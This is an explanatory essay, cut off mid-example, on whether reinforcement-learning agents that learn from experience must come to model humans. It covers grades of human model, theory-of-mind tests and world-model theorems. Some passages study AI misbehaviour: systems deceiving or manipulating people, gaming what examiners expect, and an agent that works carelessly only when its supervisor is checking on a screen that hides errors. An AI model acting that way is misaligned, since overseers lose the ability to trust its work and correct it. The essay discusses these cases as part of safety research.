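# Whether learning from real-world experience forces AI agents to model the humans around them

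## Learning from experience and the question it raises

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high scores. Chatbots get much of their ability from a different method, imitating very large amounts of human writing. Some researchers expect the most capable AI of the future to rely far less on imitation and to learn mostly from the results of its own actions. Such a system is an experience-driven agent.

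A system that imitates human writing learns a great deal about people, because people wrote the text and much of it is about them. An agent that learns from experience might never see a novel or a chat log, but the places where it could learn useful things, such as offices, markets and the internet, are full of people who react to what it does. To do its work, it may need a human model, meaning the part of an agent's knowledge that it uses to predict what people do, want, believe or approve of. Whether it needs one depends on how the training works and where it happens.

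### How an agent learns from experience

The best-known statement of the experience-driven programme is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a short April 2025 essay by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver worked on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton wrote the field's standard textbook. The essay describes a health assistant that follows one user for months through their wearable devices.

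The assistant is the agent. Its environment is everything outside it that responds to what it does, including the user's body, habits and moods, the wristband, and the gym down the road. Its observations are the information it receives from that environment, such as heart rate, hours of sleep and typed messages. Its actions might be to suggest a gym session, send some encouragement or stay quiet. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, which here might combine resting heart rate, sleep and daily activity. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to turn what it has observed into an action.

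Training runs as a loop. At step *t* the agent receives an observation, its policy picks an action, and the environment produces a new observation and a reward *r*. The learning procedure then adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, a sum of all the rewards still to come in which later ones count for less:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. Suppose that advising a hard workout gives the user a bad night (a reward of −1) and a benefit of 0.2 every day afterwards, while saying nothing brings 0. With γ at 0.9, advising the workout has a return of −1 + 1.8 = 0.8, so training will favour it over silence, but with γ at 0.5 the return is −0.8 and the preference reverses. An agent with a high γ can therefore learn to accept a loss now for later benefits.

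Silver and Sutton define a reinforcement learning algorithm loosely, as anything that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error. The agent may learn by changing its network's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds to input), or by adapting to feedback in its short-term context while the weights stay the same.

An agent may also have a world model, meaning anything it uses to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. In Silver and Sutton's example, the health assistant is choosing between recommending a local gym and a health podcast. Its world model might predict how each recommendation would affect the user's heart rate or sleep, and what the user would say in reply. The agent can then plan by trying out actions on the model and choosing the one with the best predicted reward, and it can correct the model when a prediction fails. Some of the model's predictions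 are already about a person's behaviour, though Silver and Sutton don't comment on this.

Pre-training on text uses a different signal. Kahn (2026) explains in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that a language model takes in vast amounts of text and learns which words are likely to follow which. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that such models learn from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", whereas an agent that learns from experience does something and sees what happens. For example, a health assistant trained on text learns what a doctor or a fitness columnist would probably write to a tired user, while one trained on experience learns how a particular user slept after receiving its advice.

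### The case for an "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton start from the claim that developers are running out of human data, meaning text, demonstrations and ratings that people produce and developers use directly for training. Silver and Sutton argue that most of the high-quality sources that could still improve a strong system have been used up or soon will be, and that progress from imitation alone is slowing. They give no figures for either claim. The second claim is only about imitation by itself, so further advances by systems that combine imitation with reinforcement learning would not refute it.

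They also argue that imitation cannot produce new theorems and technologies, however much text is left, because these lie outside what people have written down. Human ratings have a related limit, because raters can reward only what they recognise as good. Kahn illustrates this with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators were sure the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to winning the game. If those experts had been scoring the program's moves during training, they might well have trained it not to play that one.

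Their main evidence that experience can take over is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But AlphaProof did start from human work, and its environment was software with no people in it. It shows how far experience can take an agent in a closed formal world, and it leaves open what happens in a clinic or a market.

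Silver and Sutton expect agents of the coming era to differ from 2025's language models in four respects.

The first is the length of their experience. Language models have mostly worked in short exchanges, with little carried over from one to the next. The new agents would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, and would pursue long-term goals within it. The health assistant, for example, would have months of evidence about one person.

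The agents would also act on the world directly, whereas a chatbot only exchanges text with a user. They could operate a computer through the same screens and menus people use, call other programs, point a telescope or move a robotic arm in a laboratory.

Third, their rewards would be grounded, meaning they would measure what happened after an action rather than a person's judgement of the action beforehand. An expert who reads the assistant's exercise plan and marks it as sensible is prejudging it, whereas the user's resting heart rate six weeks later is a grounded signal. Grounded signals can still come from people, and Silver and Sutton include a user's report of pain or tiredness among them.

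The last difference is how the agents would reason. Today's models "think" in human language, often by imitating human reasoning. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and they worry that imitation passes on human errors. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and studying those people's opinions further would not have corrected the mistake. Human thought advanced through experiment, so Silver and Sutton want agents that test inherited assumptions against the world and find their own ways of thinking.

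An agent that learns without human data can still learn from its dealings with people. Silver and Sutton note in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites: "a dog learns entirely from experience, but human interaction is part of its experience." The comparison is apt because a dog learns nothing about its owner from text, yet its food, walks and scoldings all come from people, and dogs become rather good at telling when a walk is likely.

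### Who is pursuing it

Each of the two authors now has a company. Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence, in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, dates its incorporation to November 2025. Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving Google DeepMind. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, in what was then Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first major investment). By September it had hired six people as "cofounders", four of them Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. A person whom Kahn describes as familiar with Silver's thinking says he wants to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Two of the company's investors, Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, call the planned system a "superlearner" and say it will not be pre-trained.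 It is meant to learn everything from its own experience, starting with basic motor skills, in a world the company builds for the purpose.

Sutton's company, Oak Lab, is newer. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton announced it on 13 July 2026 with Khurram Javed, a former student. Both had been working at Keen Technologies, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack. Sutton is blunter than Silver about the state of the field. The Tech (2026), covering his May 2026 lecture at MIT on how agents could learn continually from experience, noted that he has called language models a "dead end" for superintelligence. Oak Lab's long-term target, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Its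 algorithms are meant to learn as events happen, without storing or replaying data. In November 2026, Javed announced an investment of undisclosed size led by the venture firms Sequoia Capital, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners, according to *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (Cole, 2026).

The two companies differ in ways that affect whether their agents will meet people. Sutton and Javed hold what they call the big world hypothesis. They explain in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview by one of their investors, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations of it need constant updating. If they are right, no simulation can replace the real world for long, and an agent will have to learn around people to become generally capable. Ineffable's plan leaves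 more room for an agent to learn without people at first. In the abstract of *The Oak Architecture*, a 2025 talk, Sutton lists world models and planning among the things AI needs, and describes a design in which every component keeps learning.

Developers of the leading commercial systems pre-train a model on text and then apply reinforcement learning, partly with human ratings and partly with checkable results, such as whether a program runs. They pre-train first because an agent that starts from nothing and tries to write software by pressing keys at random will almost never produce a working program, and so will almost never receive a reward to learn from. A text-trained model already gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those. Patel made this argument to Sutton, who rejected it.

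Whoever is right about capability, an agent on the mixed route learns to model humans from text, before it learns from experience. Predicting the next word of an argument, an apology or a sales pitch means predicting what a person would write, so a system that does it well already has a model of humans. Experience may then sharpen or distort that model, but it did not create it. The question remains open for agents that start without human text, the kind Ineffable and Oak Lab have in mind.

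### The argument

The reasons for expecting even that agent to end up modelling people can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Environments rich enough to teach an agent broad, general skills contain people.
2. An agent cannot become broadly competent in an environment without learning to predict how that environment responds to its actions.
3. Where the environment contains people, predicting its responses requires predicting what people will do.
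4. Where the reward itself comes from people, as with sales, exam results or reported pain, predicting people pays directly.

Therefore an experience-driven agent with broad competence will come to model people, even if nobody ever gives it human data.

In the health assistant example, the agent recommends going to the gym, and its reward depends on the user's heart rate some weeks later. The recommendation only has an effect if the user decides to follow it, and the user may be keen, exhausted, or tired of being given advice. An agent that ignores this will predict heart rates poorly and make poor recommendations. AlphaProof's reward doesn't depend on a decision like this, because the proof checker accepts any valid proof, whatever people think of it.

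The first three premises depend on one another, so a failure in any of them blocks that route to the conclusion. If an agent could acquire general skills in a world without people, it would have nobody to predict. If it could become competent by habit alone, without making predictions, the presence of people would not matter. And even if people were present, the agent might not need to model them individually, just as a traffic planner can forecast the morning rush without knowing why any one driver left home. The fourth premise needs less support because it applies even to a narrow agent in a simple environment, as long as people produce its reward. For example, a program rewarded with "likes" has an incentive to predict who will press the button.

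One of Silver and Sutton's claims about safety relies on something close to this argument's conclusion, although they do not make the argument themselves. They suggest that an experience-driven agent could recognise when its behaviour is causing people concern, dissatisfaction or distress, and change course. An agent that can do this has learned to tell how people are reacting to it, which is at least a basic model of humans.

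The argument often comes with a separate claim, that models of humans learned from experience would be less legible than those learned from text. Legibility is how readily an outside examiner can find out what an agent's model contains and how the agent uses it. A text-trained model learned about people through words such as "jealous" or "bored", so an examiner can look for those concepts inside it. An agent that learns from experience may represent its user through whatever internal quantities improved its predictions, which need not match any human word. Silver and Sutton concede in general terms that moving away from human data may make AI systems harder to interpret. The argument could be right even if the claim about legibility is wrong, since an agent might model people in a form that examiners can read.

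Some safety researchers would prefer certain AI systems to have no model of humans, because a system that cannot predict what people believe or approve of would struggle to deceive or manipulate them. It would also struggle to work out what its examiners hope to see, so good behaviour in a test would be better evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

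## What counts as a model of a person

An electricity grid controller that starts an extra generator shortly before 6 p.m. relies on the fact that many people get home and cook at about that time. A con artist relies on knowing what a particular victim believes and hopes for. If "human model" covers both kinds of knowledge, then a proof that a capable agent needs a human model shows very little, because the agent might need only a demand forecast. The term has to be defined before anyone can judge the argument.

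### Kumar and Garrabrant's definition

The safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant would like some AI systems to do without human models. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), they use the term for two things. The first is a model that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour and approval, or from the processes that produce those expressions. The second is a model or imitation of some other aspect of human thinking or behaviour, even if nobody is trying to capture what people want. Their example of the second is a program that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

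What people approve of can differ from what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish people's actual preferences, which are what they would want on reflection, from procedures for evaluating preferences, such as judging after a quick look. Human models in their sense capture these procedures. If residents approve a bus network because the map is attractive, an accurate human model predicts their approval, even if they later have long waits for buses.

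A model of a person predicts something about what that person will think or do, so the term is narrower than "any knowledge about people". A program that designs train seats needs data on hip widths and body weights, but those figures don't predict thoughts or behavior. Kumar and Garrabrant write about developers who choose to model humans, but the term also has to cover a human model that an experience-driven agent might acquire without anyone planning it.

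*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey by Albrecht and Stone (2017), defines a model of another agent in general terms, as a function that takes in some of the observed history of interaction and returns a prediction about that agent. The prediction may be about the agent's next action, its type of behaviour (say, "aggressive" or "defensive") or its goals and plans. Albrecht and Stone write predictions about actions as *P*(*a*ⱼ | *H*), the probability that agent *j* chooses action *a*ⱼ after history *H*.

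### Four grades of human model

Human models differ in what they predict and about whom. Four grades are worth separating:

1. An **aggregate model** predicts regularities in what many people do, such as demand peaking at 6 p.m.
2. An **individual model** predicts what a particular person will do from that person's past behaviour.
3. A **mental-state model** predicts what a person will do by working out what the person believes and wants.
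4. An **overseer model** predicts the people who evaluate the agent or can switch it off, including what they will notice and how they will react.

A system shows that it has an aggregate model by acting in advance. A grid controller with such a model starts the generator before demand rises, rather than waiting to respond. An experimenter could confirm this on a day when the peak comes late, perhaps because a televised football final delays everyone's dinner. The controller that relies on the usual pattern will start its generator too early.

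Swapping two people with different habits, without changing the totals, tests whether a system predicts individuals. If a tenant who showers at 6 a.m. exchanges flats with one who showers at 10 p.m., the building still uses the same amount of hot water at the same hours, so a boiler controller with only an aggregate model works as well as before. A controller that has learned each tenant's habits will either predict those habits in the new flats or get both tenants wrong until it relearns.

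A model of an individual can be very simple. In fictitious play, a method from 1951 that Albrecht and Stone describe, each player assumes that the other will keep choosing each move as often as in the past, without considering what the other thinks. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has played rock six times in ten, and paper and scissors twice each. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, paper has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, rock has 0 and scissors has −0.4, so the player chooses paper.

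### Beliefs and goals

A model of someone's mental states helps when they face a new situation, where their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do. Psychologists call the ability to model mental states theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, defined it as attributing mental states to oneself and others.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) compared three strategies for predicting what something will do. With the physical stance, the predictor works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. With the design stance, the predictor assumes the thing will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or chips. With the intentional stance, the predictor reasons from mental states by treating the thing as a rational agent.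 The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and then expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

In one of Dennett's examples, an observer hears Mrs Gardner on the telephone. The caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The observer predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who predicted everything by physics would have to calculate every turn and use of the brakes along the way. The observer's method, the intentional stance, is less good at fine detail. It can't predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, but it may support a confident prediction that the trader will not buy utilities today.

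Dennett held that a thing has beliefs if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. Whether an AI system has a mental-state model of people depends instead on whether the system itself takes the intentional stance towards them. For example, a player may say that a chess program "wants" to save its rook, although the program attributes no wants to the player.

The standard test for theory of mind is the false-belief task. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published its best-known version in 1985. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. The child taking the test has to say where Sally will look for the ball. A child who keeps track of Sally's belief will say the basket, but one who tracks only the ball will say the box.

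A child or a machine could also answer "basket" by applying a rule that people look for things where they last put them. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, raise this objection to experiments by Hare, Call and Tomasello, in which a low-ranking chimpanzee was more willing to go for hidden food if a dominant rival had not watched someone hide it. The chimpanzee may have understood what the rival knew, but it may just as well have learned that rivals go after food if they were facing it when it was put down. Povinelli and Vonk argue that better controls can't distinguish these explanations while the test uses a familiar cue such as gaze. The chimpanzee must notice that the rival was facing the food before it can infer that the rival saw it, and noticing that is already enough to predict what the rival will do.

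Evidence of deception has a similar problem. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett points out in *Thoughts about Thoughts* that a deceiving animal always wants some behaviour from its victim, so its success doesn't show that it was trying to produce a false belief. Twenty years after Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, Heyes judged in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (1998) that primate research had made no substantial progress on the question.

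Povinelli and Vonk, adapting a suggestion by Heyes, propose a test with two buckets. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over her head and cannot see, then puts on a blue one and can see. Later, she sees people wearing the buckets for the first time and begs them for food. If she gestures to the person in the blue bucket, she has probably used her own experience to work out what that person can see. The test only works if the colours are arbitrary and she has never seen how others behave while wearing the buckets.

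A similar test would work for an AI agent. A warehouse robot could try two visors over its own cameras and discover that only the red one blocks its view. If it then kept well clear of the first worker it met in a red visor, but not of one in a blue visor, it could not have learned to do this from records of how workers in visors walk. This would be strong evidence but not proof, because the robot might have learned from its own collisions that whatever wears red bumps into things, and extended that rule to people. Using a new test matters even more for a model trained on text, because its training data will include the Sally and Anne story many times.

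Some scientists would want more evidence than behaviour, because humans tend to see minds where there are none. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) describes a rule they recommend, under which behaviour is evidence of a cognitive ability only if the system also has some theoretical feature that justifies the inference. The robot's wide berth would then count only alongside some known fact about how the robot works.

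Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate. A parent who loses at chess to a child may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be losing on purpose. The moves fit both explanations, so a mental-state model needs other assumptions, such as what parents usually want.

### Overseers

An overseer model is about the people who oversee the agent, while an ordinary mental-state model can be about anyone. An agent might know a lot about its customers' beliefs and nothing about the engineer who reviews its logs. Kumar and Garrabrant mention things a model of the engineer could include, such as which mistakes people might make, which loopholes they might overlook and how they would respond to different behaviour from the system.

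The visor test can also be adapted here. The agent first uses an inspection screen for an unrelated job and finds that it cuts off the last column of every table. A supervisor who can reject the agent's work then checks it on that screen for the first time. On other occasions, a colleague with no authority over the agent looks at the same work on the same screen. An agent that gets careless about the last column only for the supervisor is predicting what its overseer will miss. An agent that warns the supervisor about the missing column has the same knowledge but uses it better.

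### Models nobody built or nobody uses

Developers sometimes build an explicit model, a component that predicts people, such as one for pedestrians in a driverless car. An implicit model is one that an examiner can recover from an agent's behaviour or internals although nobody built a component to hold it. For example, some of the internal activity in a policy network trained only on reward may vary with the user's boredom. Albrecht and Stone note that agents can learn to coordinate without constructing models of one another. Such agents have no explicit models of each other, but they may still have formed implicit ones. Theorems show that, under certain conditions, a capable agent's policy must encode a model of its environment.

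Kumar and Garrabrant use "implicit human models" slightly differently, to mean information about people that is contained in a task. Even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who designed them, so an agent that practises on thousands of puzzles may learn something about what puzzle designers find interesting.

An implicit model need not take the form of a set of beliefs inside the machine. Dennett thought it well confirmed that describing people in terms of beliefs and desires picks out a real pattern in their behaviour. He saw weaker support for the further claim that the brain contains a matching pattern, with a part for each belief. By the same reasoning, a robot could avoid workers in red visors without any single internal part that stands for "this person cannot see".

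An agent may also hold knowledge that plays no role in what it does. A warehouse robot could store months of video from which an analyst could reconstruct every worker's habits, but never use the video to choose its actions. Deleting the video would show whether the robot uses it, because its actions would change if it did. On Dennett's account, an internal feature is a representation only if it helps regulate behaviour, so the unused video would not count as a model. The researcher Alex Flint does not think knowledge can be reduced to its effects on action, as the title *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* indicates. For safety purposes, it seems wise to count stored information that the agent could use later, since its tasks may change.

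### Measuring human models in bits

Kumar and Garrabrant compare systems by the mutual information between a system's knowledge and human preferences. Mutual information measures how far learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. For knowledge *K* and preferences *V*,

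*I*(*K*;*V*) = Σ *p*(*k*,*v*) log₂ [ *p*(*k*,*v*) / (*p*(*k*) *p*(*v*)) ],

where the sum runs over every combination of a state of knowledge *k* and a preference *v*.

Suppose half of all households like warm evenings and half like cool ones. After a month in a home, a heating controller has set one memory cell to "warm" or "cool", and the cell matches the household's preference in 90% of homes. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

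| | Household likes warm | Household likes cool |
|---|---|---|
| Cell set to "warm" | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Cell set to "cool" | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the cell were independent of the preference, each combination would have a probability of 0.25. The mutual information is therefore 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about 0.53 bits. It would be 0 bits if the cell matched the preference half the time and 1 bit if it always matched.

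A cell that was always wrong would also carry 1 bit, because anyone who knew it was reversed could read the preference from it. The measure tracks how much a system's knowledge depends on human preferences, not whether the system serves them. That suits Kumar and Garrabrant, who are worried about faulty systems. One of their toy cases is a system whose objective has the wrong sign, so it pursues the opposite of what its designers intended.

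Mutual information works less well as a test of whether a system has a human model at all. It depends on probabilities across many homes, so nobody can calculate it from one controller on one evening. It includes information that the system can't use, such as the faint marks that light reflected from a shivering tenant leaves on the controller's plastic case. It can also arise without any observation of people. If residents of hot cities mostly like cool evenings, an outdoor thermometer carries information about their preferences, but it hardly models them. Mutual information also gives the same weight to a bit learned by counting turns of a dial as to a bit learned by understanding why someone is cold.

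Kumar and Garrabrant also apply the measure to a system's outputs and the judgement of the people who audit them. The two uses can give different results, because a system may contain a lot of information about its auditors without that information affecting the designs it gives them.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation in which Rohin Shah of DeepMind suggested a scale of human modelling from 0 to 10. Shah argued that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task and much less on where its feedback comes from. Garrabrant persuaded him that feedback on how a system reaches its results adds more information about humans than feedback on results alone. Using figures made up on the spot, Shah roughly guessed that such feedback might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten but add only 1% in a sales system,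 which would already contain a lot of it.

### Hard cases

A thermostat that learns when a family gets home has an individual model, with the household as the individual. If it were moved to another family's house, it would heat the rooms at the wrong times for a week. But it has no mental-state model, because it stores only a table of times, which could just as well run an automatic fish feeder. If the parents set off to fetch the children because they wrongly believe that school closes early today, the thermostat can't take that belief into account.

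Dennett makes a similar point about a thermostat, which could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to different equipment. He then imagines giving it an eye that can spot huddled, shivering occupants, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs it could do and makes its internal states more definitely about heat and this room. Dennett finds no moment at which it starts to represent the world. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets a stricter test, in which talk of beliefs and desires has to unify a range of behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal that seeks food in many different ways passes this test, but a thermostat fails if all it ever does is close a switch.

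Traffic-light controllers rarely get past the first grade. A controller that lengthens the green light whenever it detects a queue needs no model of humans. If it lengthens the green light shortly before the rush hour, it has an aggregate model. A controller might also learn that drivers start to jump the lights after ninety seconds on red. That is a frequency over many drivers rather than an insight into impatience, and replacing them all with drivers of similar habits would not change it.

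Chess engines fit the order of the grades less neatly. The traditional method, minimax, chooses the move that does best against an opponent who never makes a mistake. It therefore treats the opponent as trying to win, but makes no distinction between a beginner and a grandmaster. This is a minimal mental-state model with no individual or aggregate model beneath it. Albrecht and Stone report that researchers came to realize a program could do better than minimax by exploiting the limitations of real players. An engine that learned that one opponent tends to overlook knight forks would have an individual model of that opponent.

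A trading agent that forecasts prices has at least an aggregate model of people, because prices depend on what people buy and sell. Dennett imagines Martians who predict the closing Dow Jones figure days ahead by tracking particles, without ever treating the traders as having beliefs. In Dennett's view they would miss something real, since many different finger movements and sounds could have placed the same order for 500 shares. A trading agent at least represents orders, though it may not represent the reasons behind them. One could test for a mental-state model by checking whether the agent can predict which traders will sell when a false rumour reaches some of them and the correction reaches others. If it can, it may be tracking their beliefs, but if it has already observed a hundred rumours spread, it may only be using how often traders sold in those cases.

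Dogs have individual models of their owners. A dog that steals food when its owner looks away might understand that the owner can't see, or it might have learned that it doesn't get scolded when the owner's face is turned away. Povinelli and Vonk wrote about chimpanzees but expected their objection to apply to other species too. The owner is also the dog's overseer, so a dog can have a simple overseer model whether or not it has a mental-state model. An AI agent could likewise learn that long reports get approval without representing why people approve of them.

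### Other places to draw the line

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* suggests a broader definition. It describes a hypothetical AI that may model minds only in approved ways. To enforce this limit, its developers would need to know whenever it was modelling a human, which includes modelling anything that humans had partly affected. By that standard, a forecast of river pollution could count as modelling humans. The developers might let the AI model some of its programmers' intentions in more detail, though not well enough to manipulate them. This would separate knowledge of what the programmers want from knowledge of how to fool them.

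People also disagree about whether any line separates systems that model people from systems that don't. Dennett and Shah both treat modelling a person as a matter of degree. Kumar and Garrabrant treat it as closer to an either/or choice that developers should make early, because they think a system should model people either very well or not at all.

It is fairly easy to argue from the four premises that an agent in any environment full of people will form an aggregate model, and much harder to argue that it will form an overseer model. Which kind of model matters depends on the concern. For privacy, a model matters once it predicts individuals. For deception, the natural threshold is a mental-state model, but that may be too high. A program with only an aggregate model can end up misleading many readers by testing a thousand headlines and keeping whichever gets the most clicks.

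## Why a capable general agent must contain a model of its environment

The argument's second premise is that an agent cannot become broadly competent without learning to predict how its environment responds to its actions. Long before large neural networks, some engineers and roboticists believed that good control requires a model, while others built machines that seemed to work without one. Since 2025, researchers have proved a version of the premise, showing that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy must contain enough information to build a world model. The proofs do not cover agents that pursue only immediate results, and they make strong assumptions about the environment.

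### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt at a proof came from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that tries to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. In one example, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant, and the hunter's brain adjusts the aim to compensate for disturbances such as the wind and the angle of the bird's flight. Conant and Ashby hoped to show that any brain that succeeds at such tasks must model its surroundings, which would give neurology a theoretical foundation.

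In their set-up, the system is in some state *s*, the regulator makes a response *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure unpredictability by entropy,

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

which is zero if the outcome is always the same. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule *r* = *h*(*s*), with one response for each state of the system.

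For the proof, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to *z*₂. It could make the outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator's possible responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without doing any worse. Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule a model because the system's state determines the regulator's response. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, but those are needlessly complex because they vary their response to the same state without making outcomes more predictable.

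This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state. A regulator that only copied that state would count as a model, even though it had inferred nothing. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the regulator's rule may even be constant. A valve stuck at one setting would count as a model of a boiler if no other setting kept the pressure steadier. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a controller that keeps a house at exactly 5°C all winter achieves zero entropy.

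Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding conditions that force a regulator to keep a model. In a simple example, a warehouse agent inspects the stock in the morning, makes notes, and learns only in the afternoon which order it has to fill. The example assumes that the agent always makes the best possible decision and keeps its notes as short as it can to save storage. It also assumes that the orders vary enough that any difference in what the inspection revealed about the stock would change the best response to at least one possible order. The notes must then contain the same information as the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to each possible state of the stock after the inspection. The agent has to keep all of this information because it doesn't yet know which part it will need.

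*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes fewer assumptions and reaches a weaker conclusion. It calls an agent a good regulator if, from some suitable starting point, the agent and its environment stay within a set of good states indefinitely, as when a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25°C. The paper proves that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as sensor readings come in. But those beliefs may be trivial, which is how the paper explains why many simple machines work with no apparent model. The beliefs also depend on the observer, as in Dennett's intentional stance, so two observers may attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. An agent's success at keeping one thing steady is therefore poor evidence that it can predict much about the world.

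### Brooks's robots

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) used working robots to argue that much intelligent behaviour doesn't need models. He reported that a series of mobile robots had operated unsupervised in ordinary offices. The robots ran several processes in parallel, each linking perception directly to action, and had no central component that built up a picture of the office and passed it to a planner. A robot like this could avoid office workers by stopping whenever something moved in front of it, without predicting where people would walk.

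Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a chair again doesn't need to remember where it was. Brooks rejected representation as the way to build "the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems". University at Buffalo teaching notes on his paper suggest that this wording still allows for representation in language, reasoning and memory.

Model-free reinforcement learning follows a similar idea, in that developers train a policy directly on rewards without building a component that predicts the environment. Richens and colleagues accept that the wide-ranging abilities of model-free agents have largely supported Brooks's view, but cite growing evidence that such agents form implicit models anyway.

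An agent can look again to check the current state of its environment, but when it has to choose between two plans, it can't observe the result of either until it has chosen. Richens and colleagues base their proof on choices of this kind.

### Agents, goals and failure rates

People use "world model" for many things. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists video generators and learned simulators among them, and notes that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly. Richens and colleagues define the term narrowly, as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, with a known limit on the error.

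Richens and colleagues model the environment as a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability *P*ₛₛ′(*a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. They assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent has at least two actions, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent can see exactly which state it is in.

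A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several of these in order, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also allow alternative sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. Both sequences have three sub-goals, so the depth is 3.

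The agent is a policy that takes in a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns an action. Nobody expects it to be perfect. Its failure rate δ limits how far it may fall behind the best possible policy:

*P*(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × *P*(best possible policy succeeds).

If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. Theorem 1 applies to an agent that meets this standard for all goals up to depth *n*, where *n* is greater than 1. An observer can then work out an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

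|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. The result doesn't depend on the agent's training method or network architecture.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The paper's main example is a maintenance robot that finds a faulty machine. It can achieve its goal either by repairing the machine, which takes a fixed series of actions that must each succeed, or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm. If its δ is 0.1 and it starts the repair, an observer can conclude that the repair's chance of success is at least 0.9 times that of finding an engineer and raising the alarm. Otherwise, choosing the repair would have exceeded the robot's permitted failure rate.

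A single choice gives only this rough comparison. To get a number, the observer has to vary the alternatives. Suppose the observer wants to know the probability *P* that pulling a lever frees a jammed gear. The robot's goal is to go through ten trials, returning to the jammed gear and pulling the lever each time, and there are two ways to succeed:

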